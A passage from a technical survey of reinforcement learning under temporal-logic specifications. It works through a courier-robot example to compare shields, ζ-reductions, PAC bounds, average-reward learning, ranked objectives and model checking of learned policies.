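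Demonstrations can give the learner a complete winning policy before it has received any reward. For a small product, the learner can copy the solver's table exactly, but a neural network usually makes some errors. Suppose the copied policy chooses "rest" once in a thousand decisions at the crossing and is otherwise perfect. Without the block, the probability that the courier completes 1,000 rounds before it enters the storeroom is about 5%. With the block, an imperfect copy still wins with probability 1 if it gives the solver's action a fixed minimum probability in each state. Further training for reward can remove that minimum. Wen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With High-Level Task Specifications*, addresses a related problem by combining expert demonstrations with temporal logic formulas, so that the learner does not have to infer the rule from examples alone.

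The fallback leaves the learned policy unchanged but limits when the robot may follow it. In one version, the robot tosses a biased coin before every delay (any action other than the solver's). If the coin comes up heads, the robot follows the solver's strategy until it next visits $\mathit{Acc}$. A robot that keeps delaying will eventually toss heads with probability 1, and one that stops delaying is already following the solver's strategy, so it reaches $\mathit{Acc}$ either way.

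This argument assumes only that the learned policy stays in the winning region. The policy can be greedy, and it can be retrained during the run. If the courier has learned to return to the charger and stay there, the coin produces exactly the middle rows of the earlier table. A counter that limits delays gives the same protection without randomness but adds states to the product.

### Coming close to the best discounted reward

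*Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Rabin Games with Discounted Reward* (Wen and Topcu, 2015) studies when winning strategies can come arbitrarily close to the best discounted reward, as the courier's strategies can. The setting is a turn-based stochastic game with a Rabin condition and a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The controller must satisfy the condition with probability 1, and the opponent may try either to prevent this or to lower the reward. The designer knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

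They first restrict the game to the winning region. Within it, they prove that the best value over all winning strategies equals the best value over all strategies, although a winning strategy may only approach it. The controller can maximise reward for $C$ steps and then switch permanently to a winning strategy. Discounting makes everything after the switch nearly worthless, and the loss is below $\varepsilon$ if

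$$C > \frac{\log\big(\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)/R_{\max}\big)}{\log \gamma}.$$

For the courier and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 44 steps are enough. If the courier starts at the charger, it can stay there for 44 steps and then alternate between A and B forever, which gives a value of about 9.90.

This strategy meets the formal requirement but earns nothing after step 44. Wen and Topcu use a small game to show why they consider such a solution unsatisfactory. The run starts in a state that it leaves with a probability of only 0.001 per step, and the controller earns nothing until it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, any later reward will probably be worth almost nothing at the start. Measuring value only from the start would therefore hardly distinguish good behaviour from bad. They instead require the strategy to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best value from every state, and they look for strategies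 without memory, which keep this property throughout the run.

Two of their lemmas separate the two goals. Whether a memoryless strategy wins with probability 1 depends only on which actions have positive probability, and not on how large those probabilities are. The size matters for the reward. A strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value if, in every state, it takes a reward-optimal action with probability at least

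$$1 - \frac{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}{R_{\max} - \varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)\,\gamma}.$$

The controller can take reward-optimal actions most of the time and, with a small positive probability, take the actions it needs to win. Memoryless strategies can come arbitrarily close to the best value exactly when some memoryless winning strategy permits a reward-optimal action in every state.

Some Rabin conditions fail this test. In one example, the controller has to visit one state infinitely often and another only finitely often. No memoryless winning strategy can permit the reward-optimal action in the first state, so for a discount factor of 0.9, every such strategy falls short of the best value by at least 18 in some state. For a Büchi condition, the test always succeeds inside the winning region, because the uniform policy permits every surviving action and wins.

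For the courier and $\varepsilon = 1$, the robot takes the reward-optimal action in each of its five states with probability 90/91 and the other action with probability 1/91, as the formula allows. Its value from the charger is about 9.79, so it loses much less than the permitted 1, but it needs 16,653 steps on average to deliver from there. To be near-optimal from the crossing as well, it has to turn back there almost every time, even when it has just left the charger to make a delivery.

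A robot that leaves the charger with probability 0.01 and completes its rounds delivers about 160 times as often. At the crossing with B due, its value is about 6.37, which is 2.63 below the best possible, so it fails the requirement for $\varepsilon = 1$, although its value from the charger is within 0.4 of the best. Near-optimality from every state is a reasonable goal if the reward matters most. A designer who also cares how often the robot delivers has to include that in the specification or the reward.

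Wen and Topcu also show how to check whether an exactly optimal winning strategy exists. The solver restricts the game to its winning region, computes the optimal values, deletes every action that is not reward-optimal, and computes the winning region again. For the courier, this leaves only "stay" at the charger, and the second winning region is empty, so the check fails. If the courier instead earned 1 for every completed round, the reward-optimal actions would exactly match the solver's, and the check would succeed.

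### Learning such a strategy when the reward is unknown

The method so far requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Wen and Topcu, in *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), remove both requirements. They consider LTL specifications that have a deterministic Büchi automaton and that some strategy can satisfy with probability 1. For each, they prove that a memoryless strategy can win with probability 1 and come within any $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best discounted reward. They also give an algorithm that learns such a strategy while the system is running. As far as they know, this was the first result of its kind for stochastic games with separate goals for the specification and the reward.

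The algorithm builds on R-MAX, a reinforcement learning algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. R-MAX counts how often the learner has taken each action in each state. Until the count reaches a fixed number $m$, R-MAX treats the action as leading to the highest possible reward forever, a value of 10 for the courier. It calculates the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it. The learner then either earns a nearly optimal reward or soon takes an action that it has tried fewer than $m$ times in that state. The second case can occur only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many state-action pairs and each needs only $m$ tries.

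R-MAX alone would end with the courier staying at the charger. The chapter of Wen's dissertation with the same title as the 2016 paper gives a construction that combines the learned values with the specification. It replaces each of the controller's states with a random choice between two branches. The first branch offers only actions whose learned values are close to the best. The second, reached with a small probability that depends on $\varepsilon$, offers all the actions of the original state. A solver computes a winning strategy for this modified game, and translating it back gives a strategy that usually maximises reward and occasionally makes progress. For the courier at the charger, the first branch offers "stay", and the strategy chooses "go" in the second.

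The learner needs the set of possible transitions to compute a winning strategy before it has any data. It also needs an upper bound on the reward, which R-MAX uses for actions it has not tried often enough. The restriction to deterministic Büchi automata excludes formulas such as $FG\,a$.

"Probably approximately correct" means that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best after a number of samples that one can bound in advance. An algorithm usually counts as efficient in this sense if the bound is polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Polynomial bounds can still be very large. Suppose the courier wants to estimate the success probability of "slow" well enough to know the value of any fixed policy within 0.1. An error of $\Delta$ in this probability changes the value by at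 most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \cdot 10\,\Delta = 90\,\Delta,$$

so $\Delta$ must be at most 1/900. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, about 1.5 million attempts are enough for a confidence of 95%. This calculation covers the worst case, and the courier would waste most of these attempts, since the best value at the charger does not depend on "slow" at all.

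In an example in Wen's dissertation, a system moves on a grid with a light that switches on and off, and each setting makes a different area dangerous. The specification refers to the lower left and upper right blocks of the grid. The learned strategy takes its preferred actions with high probability and other actions with low probability, as the construction prescribes. Wen compares the learned strategy's values with those of the initial winning strategy and of an optimal strategy that may not satisfy the specification.

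### Starting from the most permissive strategy in Uppaal

A learner can safely become greedy if the specification has a deadline instead of a condition that must hold infinitely often. David, Jensen and colleagues use this in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (2014) for continuous-time scheduling problems, where a process must finish before a deadline at the lowest expected cost. They implemented their method in a new version of the tool Uppaal-Tiga, and it later became part of Uppaal Stratego.

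The solver first treats the environment as an opponent that may choose the worst possible durations. If time cannot stand still, reaching a goal before a deadline is a safety property, so a most permissive winning strategy exists. The learner starts from a uniform version of this strategy, which chooses at random among all the moves that still guarantee the deadline. It then repeats the following steps:

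- It simulates runs with the current strategy, now with random durations.
- It keeps the cheapest runs and fits a new strategy to the choices made in them.
- It makes the new strategy deterministic and estimates its expected cost with further simulations.
- If the result is better than the best strategy so far, it stores it.
- If several attempts in a row bring no improvement, it returns to the uniform strategy, which helps it escape from local minima.

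Every strategy in this loop picks only moves that the permissive strategy allows, so it meets the deadline even if the learner draws wrong conclusions from its samples. Such mistakes can still raise the cost.

One of their examples shows how much the learner can gain. A process begins with a step that takes between 0 and 100 time units, with all durations equally likely. The controller then chooses how to finish:

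| Choice | Longest duration | Expected cost | Safe for a deadline of 210 if the first step took |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 140 | 160 | at most 70 |
| a | 120 | 270 | at most 90 |
| wait | 100 | 380 | any time up to 100 |

Without a deadline, the controller should always choose b, at an expected cost of 160. With a deadline of 210, the solver's ordinary strategy always waits, which is safe but costs 380. The best strategy that meets the deadline picks the cheapest safe option each time, for an expected cost of

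$$0.7 \times 160 + 0.2 \times 270 + 0.1 \times 380 = 204.$$

Guaranteeing the deadline therefore adds 44 to the lowest possible cost, while using the solver's first strategy without learning would add 220. This example can be solved by hand. David and colleagues report that their method was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact methods on a large collection of problems similar to job-shop scheduling.

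### Whether a winning start speeds up learning

That comparison does not measure the benefit of a winning start, because the exact methods do not learn from samples. Wen's comparison of values does not measure it either, because it concerns the quality of the strategies. A direct test would run the same learner from a winning start and from an ordinary one, with the same actions blocked in both runs, since blocking alone can help a learner.

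This separate effect can be large, as the courier example shows. If the courier starts at the crossing and picks uniformly among all the actions, including "rest" and "fast", it has only a 31% chance of earning a reward before it gets stuck. If a program blocks those two actions, the courier earns its first reward with probability 1, after 8 steps on average. The block would help an ordinary learner just as much, even if it began by acting at random instead of following a winning strategy.

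The benefit of following the solver's strategy depends on where the reward is. If the reward is at the far end of the 20-cell corridor, the solver's strategy leads straight to it, while choosing actions uniformly at random takes about two million steps. For the courier, the solver's strategy never finds the reward because it never stays at the charger. A policy that takes the solver's action with probability 0.9 and another surviving action otherwise finds the reward in both cases, after about 72 steps in the corridor and about 44 in the courier's building.

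## Learning when the transition graph is unknown

A solver can compute a winning strategy only if it knows which transitions are possible. The designer cannot provide this information if the courier robot has no map of the building or if the floor might be slippery. The automaton can still be built, because it depends only on the formula. The learner can run it alongside the system, updating it with each new label, and derive a reward from visits to accepting states. The robot then learns to satisfy the specification by trial and error, so it sometimes ends up on the stairs while learning.

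### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used deterministic Rabin automata. The learner learns one policy for each Rabin pair, with a positive reward in the states that must recur, a penalty in the states that must eventually stop recurring, and 0 elsewhere. A graph search then determines which of these policies, if any, satisfies the formula with probability 1. They claim that if such a policy exists, this procedure finds one, provided that the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

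Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted the claim with an example of four cells arranged in a square. A robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row is the first goal, the other cell in its column is the second, and the opposite corner is forbidden. In every cell the robot can rest or go. "Go" moves it to the neighbour in the same row with probability $p$ and to the neighbour in the same column otherwise. The robot must avoid the forbidden cell and eventually stay at one goal forever, which it can do with probability 1 by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

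The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal, and a learner that works with the first pair earns nothing by resting at the second goal. If it lands there, it goes again, which takes it to the forbidden cell with probability $p$ and back to the start otherwise. Its probability $x$ of ending at the first goal satisfies

$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The policy learned for the second pair succeeds with probability $1/(1+p)$. With $p = 1/2$, both learned policies succeed with probability 2/3, although another policy always succeeds. The learner cannot commit to a pair in advance, because the goal it reaches depends on chance.

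Another counterexample in the same paper has only one pair and no states to avoid, so it amounts to a deterministic Büchi automaton. Reward accumulates there with every accepting visit, but the Büchi condition requires only that the visits never end. Suppose one policy always visits an accepting state every ten steps. With probability 0.5, another policy visits one at every step, and otherwise it never visits one. The first policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 but earns an average reward of only 0.1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the second.

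### Ending the run at a random accepting visit

Hahn and colleagues solve both problems by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and a reward that the learner can earn only once. They add a state $t$ to the product, and a run that reaches $t$ stays there. Each accepting transition leads to $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a parameter between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of its original outcomes are multiplied by $\zeta$. The learner earns a reward of 1 for reaching $t$ and no other reward. Without discounting, its expected reward is therefore the probability of reaching $t$. A program can do this without building the product by ending the episode with probability $1-\zeta$ after each accepting transition and giving the reward when it does.

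For the courier, the accepting transitions are those into $(B,q_2)$, so every completed delivery may end the run successfully. Let $v$ be the probability of reaching $t$ for a robot that always takes "fast" when B is due. Each trip reaches the depot with probability 0.9. The run then either ends there or continues with another round, which gives

$$v = 0.9\,\big((1-\zeta) + \zeta v\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{0.9\,(1-\zeta)}{1 - 0.9\,\zeta}.$$

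If the robot always takes "slow" instead, the factor 0.9 becomes 1, and so does $v$.

| $\zeta$ | Success with "fast" | Success with "slow" | Average steps to success with "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1 | about 50 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 1 | about 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 1 | about 5,000 |

A higher $\zeta$ separates good and bad strategies more clearly, but the learner has to wait longer for its reward.

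To see why the method works in general, let $a$ be the probability that an arbitrary memoryless strategy satisfies the Büchi condition in the original product, and let $p$ be the probability that it reaches $t$ in the modified one. A run in the original product eventually settles in a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. If this set contains an accepting transition, the run takes it infinitely often, so in the modified product it reaches $t$ with probability 1. Hence $p \ge a$.

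The two probabilities differ only because a run can reach $t$ early, before it would have settled in a set without accepting transitions. A run that takes $k$ accepting transitions before it settles can leave early with probability at most $1 - \zeta^k \le k(1-\zeta)$. If $f$ is the average number of these transitions, then

$$a \;\le\; p \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\, f.$$

The robot that always takes "fast" makes 9 deliveries on average before it ends on the stairs, so for $\zeta = 0.99$ the upper bound is 0.09. The exact value is about 0.083.

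A finite product has only finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies, so there is a gap between the highest value of $a$ and the next highest. If $(1-\zeta)f$ is smaller than this gap for every such strategy, the strategy with the highest $p$ also has the highest $a$. The learner cannot calculate how large $\zeta$ must be without a model. But if some strategy wins with probability 1, every $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 is enough, because $p = 1$ only if the run cannot settle in a rejecting set.

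The method also works for turn-based stochastic games with a deterministic Büchi automaton, because the same inequality holds for every pair of memoryless strategies and neither player needs memory for Büchi or reachability objectives. The learner then maximises over its own actions and minimises over the opponent's. This argument does not apply to Rabin conditions.

### From values to behaviour

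The learned values show which actions are compatible with winning, but not when to take them. In the courier's modified product, "fast" has a value of 0.9 at the crossing and "rest" has a value of 0. Every action that the solver left in the winning region has a value of 1, including "stay" at the charger, because delay does not lower the probability of eventually reaching $t$. A robot that breaks ties in favour of "stay" therefore never makes a delivery.

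The tool Mungojerrie, which Hahn and colleagues used for their experiments, therefore chooses uniformly among all actions with the highest value. For the courier, this gives the uniform policy on the winning region, and that policy wins with probability 1. The learner reaches the solver's result without knowing the graph, but only in the limit of infinite experience.

In practice, learners often use a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which removes the ties by making delays costly. It also brings back the old problem with "fast". In the courier's case, the learner prefers "slow" exactly when

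$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1 - 0.5\,\gamma} > 0.9\,\gamma, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma > \tfrac{8}{9},$$

whatever the value of $\zeta$. The discount factor must also suit the length of the run. At $\zeta = 0.99$, the strategy that alternates and takes "slow" is worth 0.67 with $\gamma = 0.999$ but only 0.016 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Hahn and colleagues tested the reduction on 21 models with up to 122 states, including a grid and a traffic network from Sadigh and colleagues. The model checker confirmed the probabilities that the learner found. They also tested how the choice of $\zeta$ affects learning, using a model in which the agent chooses between two chains of states. Every transition in the first chain is accepting, but the chain leads to a rejecting end. The second has no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting end. The theory allows any $\zeta$ here, since the second chain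 wins with probability 1. But if the first chain has 20 accepting transitions and $\zeta$ is 0.5, only about one run in a million fails to reach $t$, so a learner with limited data can't distinguish the two choices. After 20,000 episodes, Q-learning with a low $\zeta$ rated them equally and mixed them, which gave a success probability of 0.5. As $\zeta$ approached 1, the success probability jumped to 1. The estimate for the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

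### Discounting only where it is needed

In 2019, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues avoided the random ending by making the discount factor depend on the state. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) uses this scheme with a single small number $r$. An accepting state gives a reward of $r$ and has a discount factor of $1-r$. All other states give no reward and have a discount factor of $1-r^2$. As $r$ shrinks toward 0, delays between accepting visits stop reducing the return, which approaches 1 for a run that visits accepting states infinitely often and 0 for any other run.

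With $r = 0.01$, the courier's strategy with "slow" has a value of about 0.95 from the start, and the one with "fast" has a value of about 0.08. "Slow" is better for every $r$ below 1/3, but the designer still has to guess a small enough $r$ without a map of the building.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) also derives the reward from a limit-deterministic automaton. The automaton can have several accepting sets, and an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. For finite systems, the paper proves that the learner converges to a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and the method estimates this probability during learning. The paper also extends the approach to continuous states by replacing the table of values with a neural network. The convergence proof does not cover this extension, so the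 evidence for it comes from experiments. One test is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, on which an earlier general-purpose deep learner had failed to score any points. The game rarely awards points, but the formula gives the learner intermediate goals.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

All these methods converge in the limit, and for most LTL formulas no learner can guarantee more without further knowledge of the system. Suppose two corridors, east and west, lead from the crossing C to the depot B. An attempt at either reaches B half the time and otherwise returns the robot to C, except that in one corridor each attempt also has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of ending on the stairs. The robot can win with probability 1 by always using the other corridor.

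Suppose someone claims that a learning algorithm will return a good policy after $N$ steps, with a person available to reset the robot. If $\varepsilon = 1/(100N)$, the learner encounters the stairs with probability at most 1%. If it doesn't encounter them, its data don't distinguish east from west. A run with infinitely many deliveries must use at least one corridor infinitely often, and doing so in the dangerous one is fatal with probability 1. Any policy's success probabilities in the two possible buildings therefore add up to at most 1. In at least one of the buildings, the learner has at least a 49% chance of returning a policy that succeeds with probability at most 1/2, although the best policy always succeeds.

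More data does not help, because for any larger $N$ there is a smaller $\varepsilon$ that makes $N$ samples insufficient. Much simpler formulas have the same problem. For "never X", suppose the robot must choose one of two rooms and stay there forever, and one of them has a trapdoor to X that opens with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The same example works for "eventually B" if that room has an exit to B instead of the trapdoor.

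This argument does not apply to specifications that are always decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "B within 50 steps". If a model estimates every action's outcome probabilities with a total error of at most $\delta$, the probability of any event within $H$ steps is off by at most $H\delta$. In the real system, the best policy for the estimated model then satisfies the specification with a probability at most $2H\delta$ below the optimum. For $H = 50$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires $\delta$ to be at most 0.001. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1.8 million attempts at "slow" are enough to estimate its success probability this closely with 95% confidence. This worst-case figure is finite and does not depend on any hidden $\varepsilon$.

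The choice of reward cannot remove this limitation. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof by Alur and colleagues that no robust translation of general LTL into discounted rewards preserves optimality. It also reports that in 2024 Le and colleagues translated every ω-regular specification into an average-reward objective, which a learner can approach through a sequence of discounted problems. This approach preserves optimality in the limit and assumes that the learner can restart the system.

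### What knowledge restores a bound

It helps to know a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, the chance of missing a particular one in $m$ tries of its state-action pair is at most $(1-p_{\min})^m$. The courier's original MDP has 10 state-action pairs, each of which could lead to any of 5 places, so there are at most 50 transitions to miss. With $p_{\min} = 0.1$, trying each pair 66 times reveals the complete support with 95% confidence. With $p_{\min} = 0.001$, each pair needs 6,905 tries. Someone has to return the robot from the stairs and the storeroom during this phase. Afterwards, a solver can compute the winning region as before, with the same confidence in the result as in the learned graph.

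Hasanbeig and colleagues describe an earlier method for reachability that needs such a limit, which they consider a drawback because the designer must know it in advance. The limit is easier to justify for some systems than for others. A designer may know that a motor fails at least once in a hundred attempts if it can fail at all, but tests tend to miss a very rare fault on the stairs.

A time horizon can replace this limit. In 2014, Fu and Topcu combined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning with temporal logic. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the method estimates an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, forms the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton, and computes values over $T$ steps that lie within a chosen error of the true satisfaction probability. The error bound depends on $T$ being long enough for the system. In the building with two corridors, any horizon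 much shorter than $1/\varepsilon$ would make the dangerous corridor look safe.

A learner that knows the full graph needs samples only to improve the reward, as in Wen and Topcu's 2016 algorithm. A partial map can also help. If a floor plan rules out any route from the west corridor to the stairs, the learner can choose between the corridors immediately, even if every other probability is unknown.

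### Shields for an estimated model

A shield has the same difficulty because it must allow or block an action before the learner has enough data to show whether the action is safe. Suppose the courier has tried "slow" $n$ times without ending on the stairs. With 95% confidence, the probability of this accident is then at most about $3/n$. This bound never reaches zero, so a shield for absolute safety must block "slow" however large $n$ is, unless somebody rules out the transition by other means.

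The 2026 robust shield by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues works with uncertain transition probabilities and limits the total risk instead. After 3,000 attempts without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 0.001, the same as on the slippery floor, so this shield would again allow only about ten attempts at "slow" under a total risk limit of 1%. Completing 100 rounds takes about 200 attempts on average, so staying within the limit requires an accident rate of at most 0.00005. The robot would need about 60,000 attempts without an accident to establish that.

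As the data accumulate, the designer can narrow the range between episodes, which allows more actions. But the robot has to try most of these actions while the shield still forbids them. A simulator, a test building or a robot that can survive the stairs solves this problem, provided the results carry over to the place where the robot will work.

### Learning in one unbroken run

The $\zeta$ reduction ends episodes, and learners usually begin the next one at the starting state. A robot that works continuously may have no one to restart it. Kazemi and colleagues (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, March 2026) therefore train the learner in a single run to maximise the average reward per step. They argue that discounting is poorly suited to this setting. How high the discount factor must be depends on the environment's unknown dynamics, as the courier's threshold of 8/9 does, and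 many algorithms become unstable as the factor approaches 1.

The method covers absolute liveness specifications, which are satisfiable specifications that still hold when any finite prefix is added to a satisfying run. In LTL, $\varphi$ is then equivalent to $F\varphi$. The formulas $GF A \wedge GF B$ and $FG A$ qualify, but $G\neg X$ does not, because adding one X at the beginning violates it. The method also assumes a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Together, these conditions imply that the best probability of satisfying the specification is either 0 or 1, and that no early mistake can lower it.

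The product with an automaton can lose this property. With a limit-deterministic automaton for $FG a \vee FG \neg a$, for example, a learner that has made the wrong jump could never try the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state while the system itself stays where it is. The learner earns

- 1 for each accepting transition,
- a negative amount $c$ for each reset,
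- 0 for everything else.

If $c$ is low enough, a policy that resets forever has a negative average reward, so an optimal memoryless policy resets only finitely often. After its last reset, it must keep accepting if acceptance is possible. The steps before that reset do not matter because the specification is an absolute liveness property.

The argument fails for policies with unlimited memory. Suppose an agent should satisfy $FG a$. It stays at $a$ for one step, takes a step elsewhere and resets, then does the same with a stay of two steps, then three, and so on. Its average reward approaches that of staying at $a$ forever, yet it violates the formula. The learner avoids this problem because it considers only memoryless policies on the product.

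It uses differential Q-learning, which replaces discounting with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the best average reward. After a step from $s$ by $a$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it computes the error

$$\Delta = r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and then adds $\alpha\Delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ and $\eta\alpha\Delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\eta$ a positive constant. The proof requires every state-action pair to keep receiving updates at comparable rates.

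The courier's building is not communicating, because the robot cannot leave the storeroom or the stairs. Suppose a caretaker carries the robot back to the crossing after one step in either place. The method then applies to $GF A \wedge GF B$ and learns to take "fast". A round with "fast" takes about 4.2 steps on average, including rescues, compared with 5 for "slow", so "fast" produces more accepting transitions per step. The robot falls once in every nine rounds. The liveness part of the specification holds with probability 1, but "never X" fails with probability 1. A designer who needs both has to add a shield or give safety a higher priority.

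Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the $\zeta$ reduction and with state-dependent discounting. They first trained each method without restarts, using 200 random settings per task and 10 million steps per setting. On many tasks, no setting of the older methods produced a policy that satisfied the specification, while the new method succeeded with some settings on every task. This comparison favours the new method by design, because the older methods guarantee convergence only with restarts. In another comparison, the older methods could restart and all three had settings tuned by hand. The table shows training times in seconds for six of the ten tasks.

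| Task | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | $\zeta$ reduction, with restarts | State-dependent discounting, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

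The new method was the fastest on three of the ten tasks and the slowest on three others, including the two with the largest products. It had to recover from its own mistakes, while the other methods regularly returned to a good starting state. All the experiments used tables of values, and function approximation is left to future work.

### Ranking the specification above the reward

So far, the learner has earned reward only for satisfying the specification. The system may also have its own reward, such as the courier's 1 for each step at the charger. Adding the two rewards lets a large enough system reward outweigh the specification. Several methods instead rank the objectives and use a lower-ranked one only to choose among the best policies for a higher-ranked one.

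Bozkurt and colleagues rank safety first, the rest of the LTL specification second and the discounted reward third. Their learner keeps a separate table of values for each. In every state, it first discards actions whose safety value is more than a threshold below the best, then those whose value for the LTL specification is too low. It usually takes the remaining action with the highest reward value, but with a small probability $v$ it picks at random from all the remaining actions. This randomness makes the policy visit accepting states infinitely often, as it does for the uniform policy on a winning region.

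The order of the objectives matters in a test on a 5-by-6 grid, where the robot slips sideways with probability 0.2. One route satisfies the LTL task with probability 1 and the safety rule with probability 0.8. The other always satisfies the safety rule but completes the task with probability 0.64. A learner that combines the task and the safety rule into one formula chooses the first route, since 0.8 exceeds 0.64. The ranked learner chooses the second because it puts the safety rule first. It needed about 131,000 episodes of roughly 1,000 steps each. After reaching the reward cell, its policy earned a return of about 85 out of a possible 88, with $v = 0.05$.

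Applied to the courier, the same rule would usually send the robot back to the charger and keep it there. With $v = 0.05$, a delivery from the charger would take 3,240 steps on average. The thresholds, which ended at 0.05 in the experiment, are also critical. On the slippery floor, "slow" has a safety value only 0.001 below the best, so the learner would treat it as safe on every trip, and the risk would grow as it does under a shield that checks each action separately. A smaller threshold needs more accurate estimates, so the limit on samples applies again. The learner is also unsafe during training, because it begins by taking a random action half the time.

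The ω-regular reward machines of Hahn and colleagues also rank the specification above a discounted reward, but without a separate level for safety. They attach rewards to the transitions of a Büchi automaton, so the designer can express preferences that the formula leaves open. For example, the formula can require an office robot to deliver both mail and coffee, while the reward favours collecting the mail first so that the coffee stays hot. In the patrol with the loose wire, marking one state of the reward machine as accepting was enough for Q-learning to find the route that avoids the hazard.

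For average reward, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the automaton's state. While the bit is 0, the learner earns the system's own reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with probability $\beta$. The learner then receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition, which switches the bit back to 0. Resets are possible here too, but they incur a penalty. The learner thus pursues the reward most of the time and has to make progress on the specification at random times.

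If the courier uses this method within its five winning states, it stays at the charger until the bit switches and then delivers by the direct route. With $\beta = 0.01$, this is nearly the same as the earlier policy, which leaves the charger with probability 0.01 and earns 0.95 per step. The courier does not turn back at the crossing, because the bit records that a delivery is still due.

They prove that for a small enough $\beta$ and large enough penalties, the learned policy satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. Letting $\beta$ shrink towards 0 during the run achieves the best average reward exactly but requires unlimited memory. In seven case studies with up to 896 product states, every learned policy satisfied its specification with probability 1 after less than 2 seconds of training. The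 average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six of them and 0.1 below it in the seventh, "vessels".

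## Checking the learned policy and finding what went wrong

Most of the learning methods guarantee a good policy only in the limit of infinite training, but every training run is finite. Once training has stopped, a model checker can compute the probability that the policy satisfies the specification. This is easier than finding a policy, because fixing the policy turns the product into a Markov chain, where chance alone determines the next state.

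### The check step by step

1. Fix the policy exactly as the robot will run it, including any remaining exploration, shield or fallback. If the policy has memory beyond the automaton state, such as a counter of delays, add that memory to the state.
2. Start from the initial product state and add every state that the policy can reach. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $a$ in $s$, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability
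$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T^\times(s,a)(s').$$
3. Find the bottom components, which are sets of states that a run can never leave and in which every state can reach every other.
4. Test whether each bottom component contains an accepting state.

In a finite Markov chain, a run enters some bottom component with probability 1 and then visits every state in it infinitely often. The probability that the policy satisfies the specification is therefore the probability of entering a bottom component that contains an accepting state. This probability is 1 if all the bottom components contain one. Otherwise, the checker computes it by solving linear equations.

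The first courier policy leaves the charger with probability 0.01 at each step and then completes the round directly. Its chain has four states:

| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| $(C,q_0)$ | $(A,q_1)$ |
| $(A,q_1)$ | $(A,q_1)$ with 0.99, $(C,q_1)$ with 0.01 |
| $(C,q_1)$ | $(B,q_2)$ with 0.5, $(C,q_1)$ with 0.5 |
| $(B,q_2)$ | $(C,q_0)$ |

Each state can reach the other three, so they form the only bottom component. This component contains $(B,q_2)$, so the policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.

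The second policy goes to the charger and never leaves. Its chain moves from $(C,q_0)$ to $(A,q_1)$ and stays there. The only bottom component is $\{(A,q_1)\}$, which has no accepting state, so the probability of satisfying the specification is 0. This policy still earns more reward than the first one, so comparing rewards would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The fault is also visible in the component's only state, where the robot is at the charger and $q_1$ means that it has to visit B next.

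Some policies fall in between, such as one that takes "fast" on the robot's first trip to B and "slow" from then on. This policy needs one extra bit of memory. The chain then has two bottom components, the stairs and the endless round, and a run enters the endless round with probability 0.9.

### What simulation can show

A simulation produces finite runs. One run that ends on the stairs refutes "never X", but no finite run can prove or refute "B infinitely often", because a robot may stop delivering after a million deliveries, or make infinitely many after a million steps without one.

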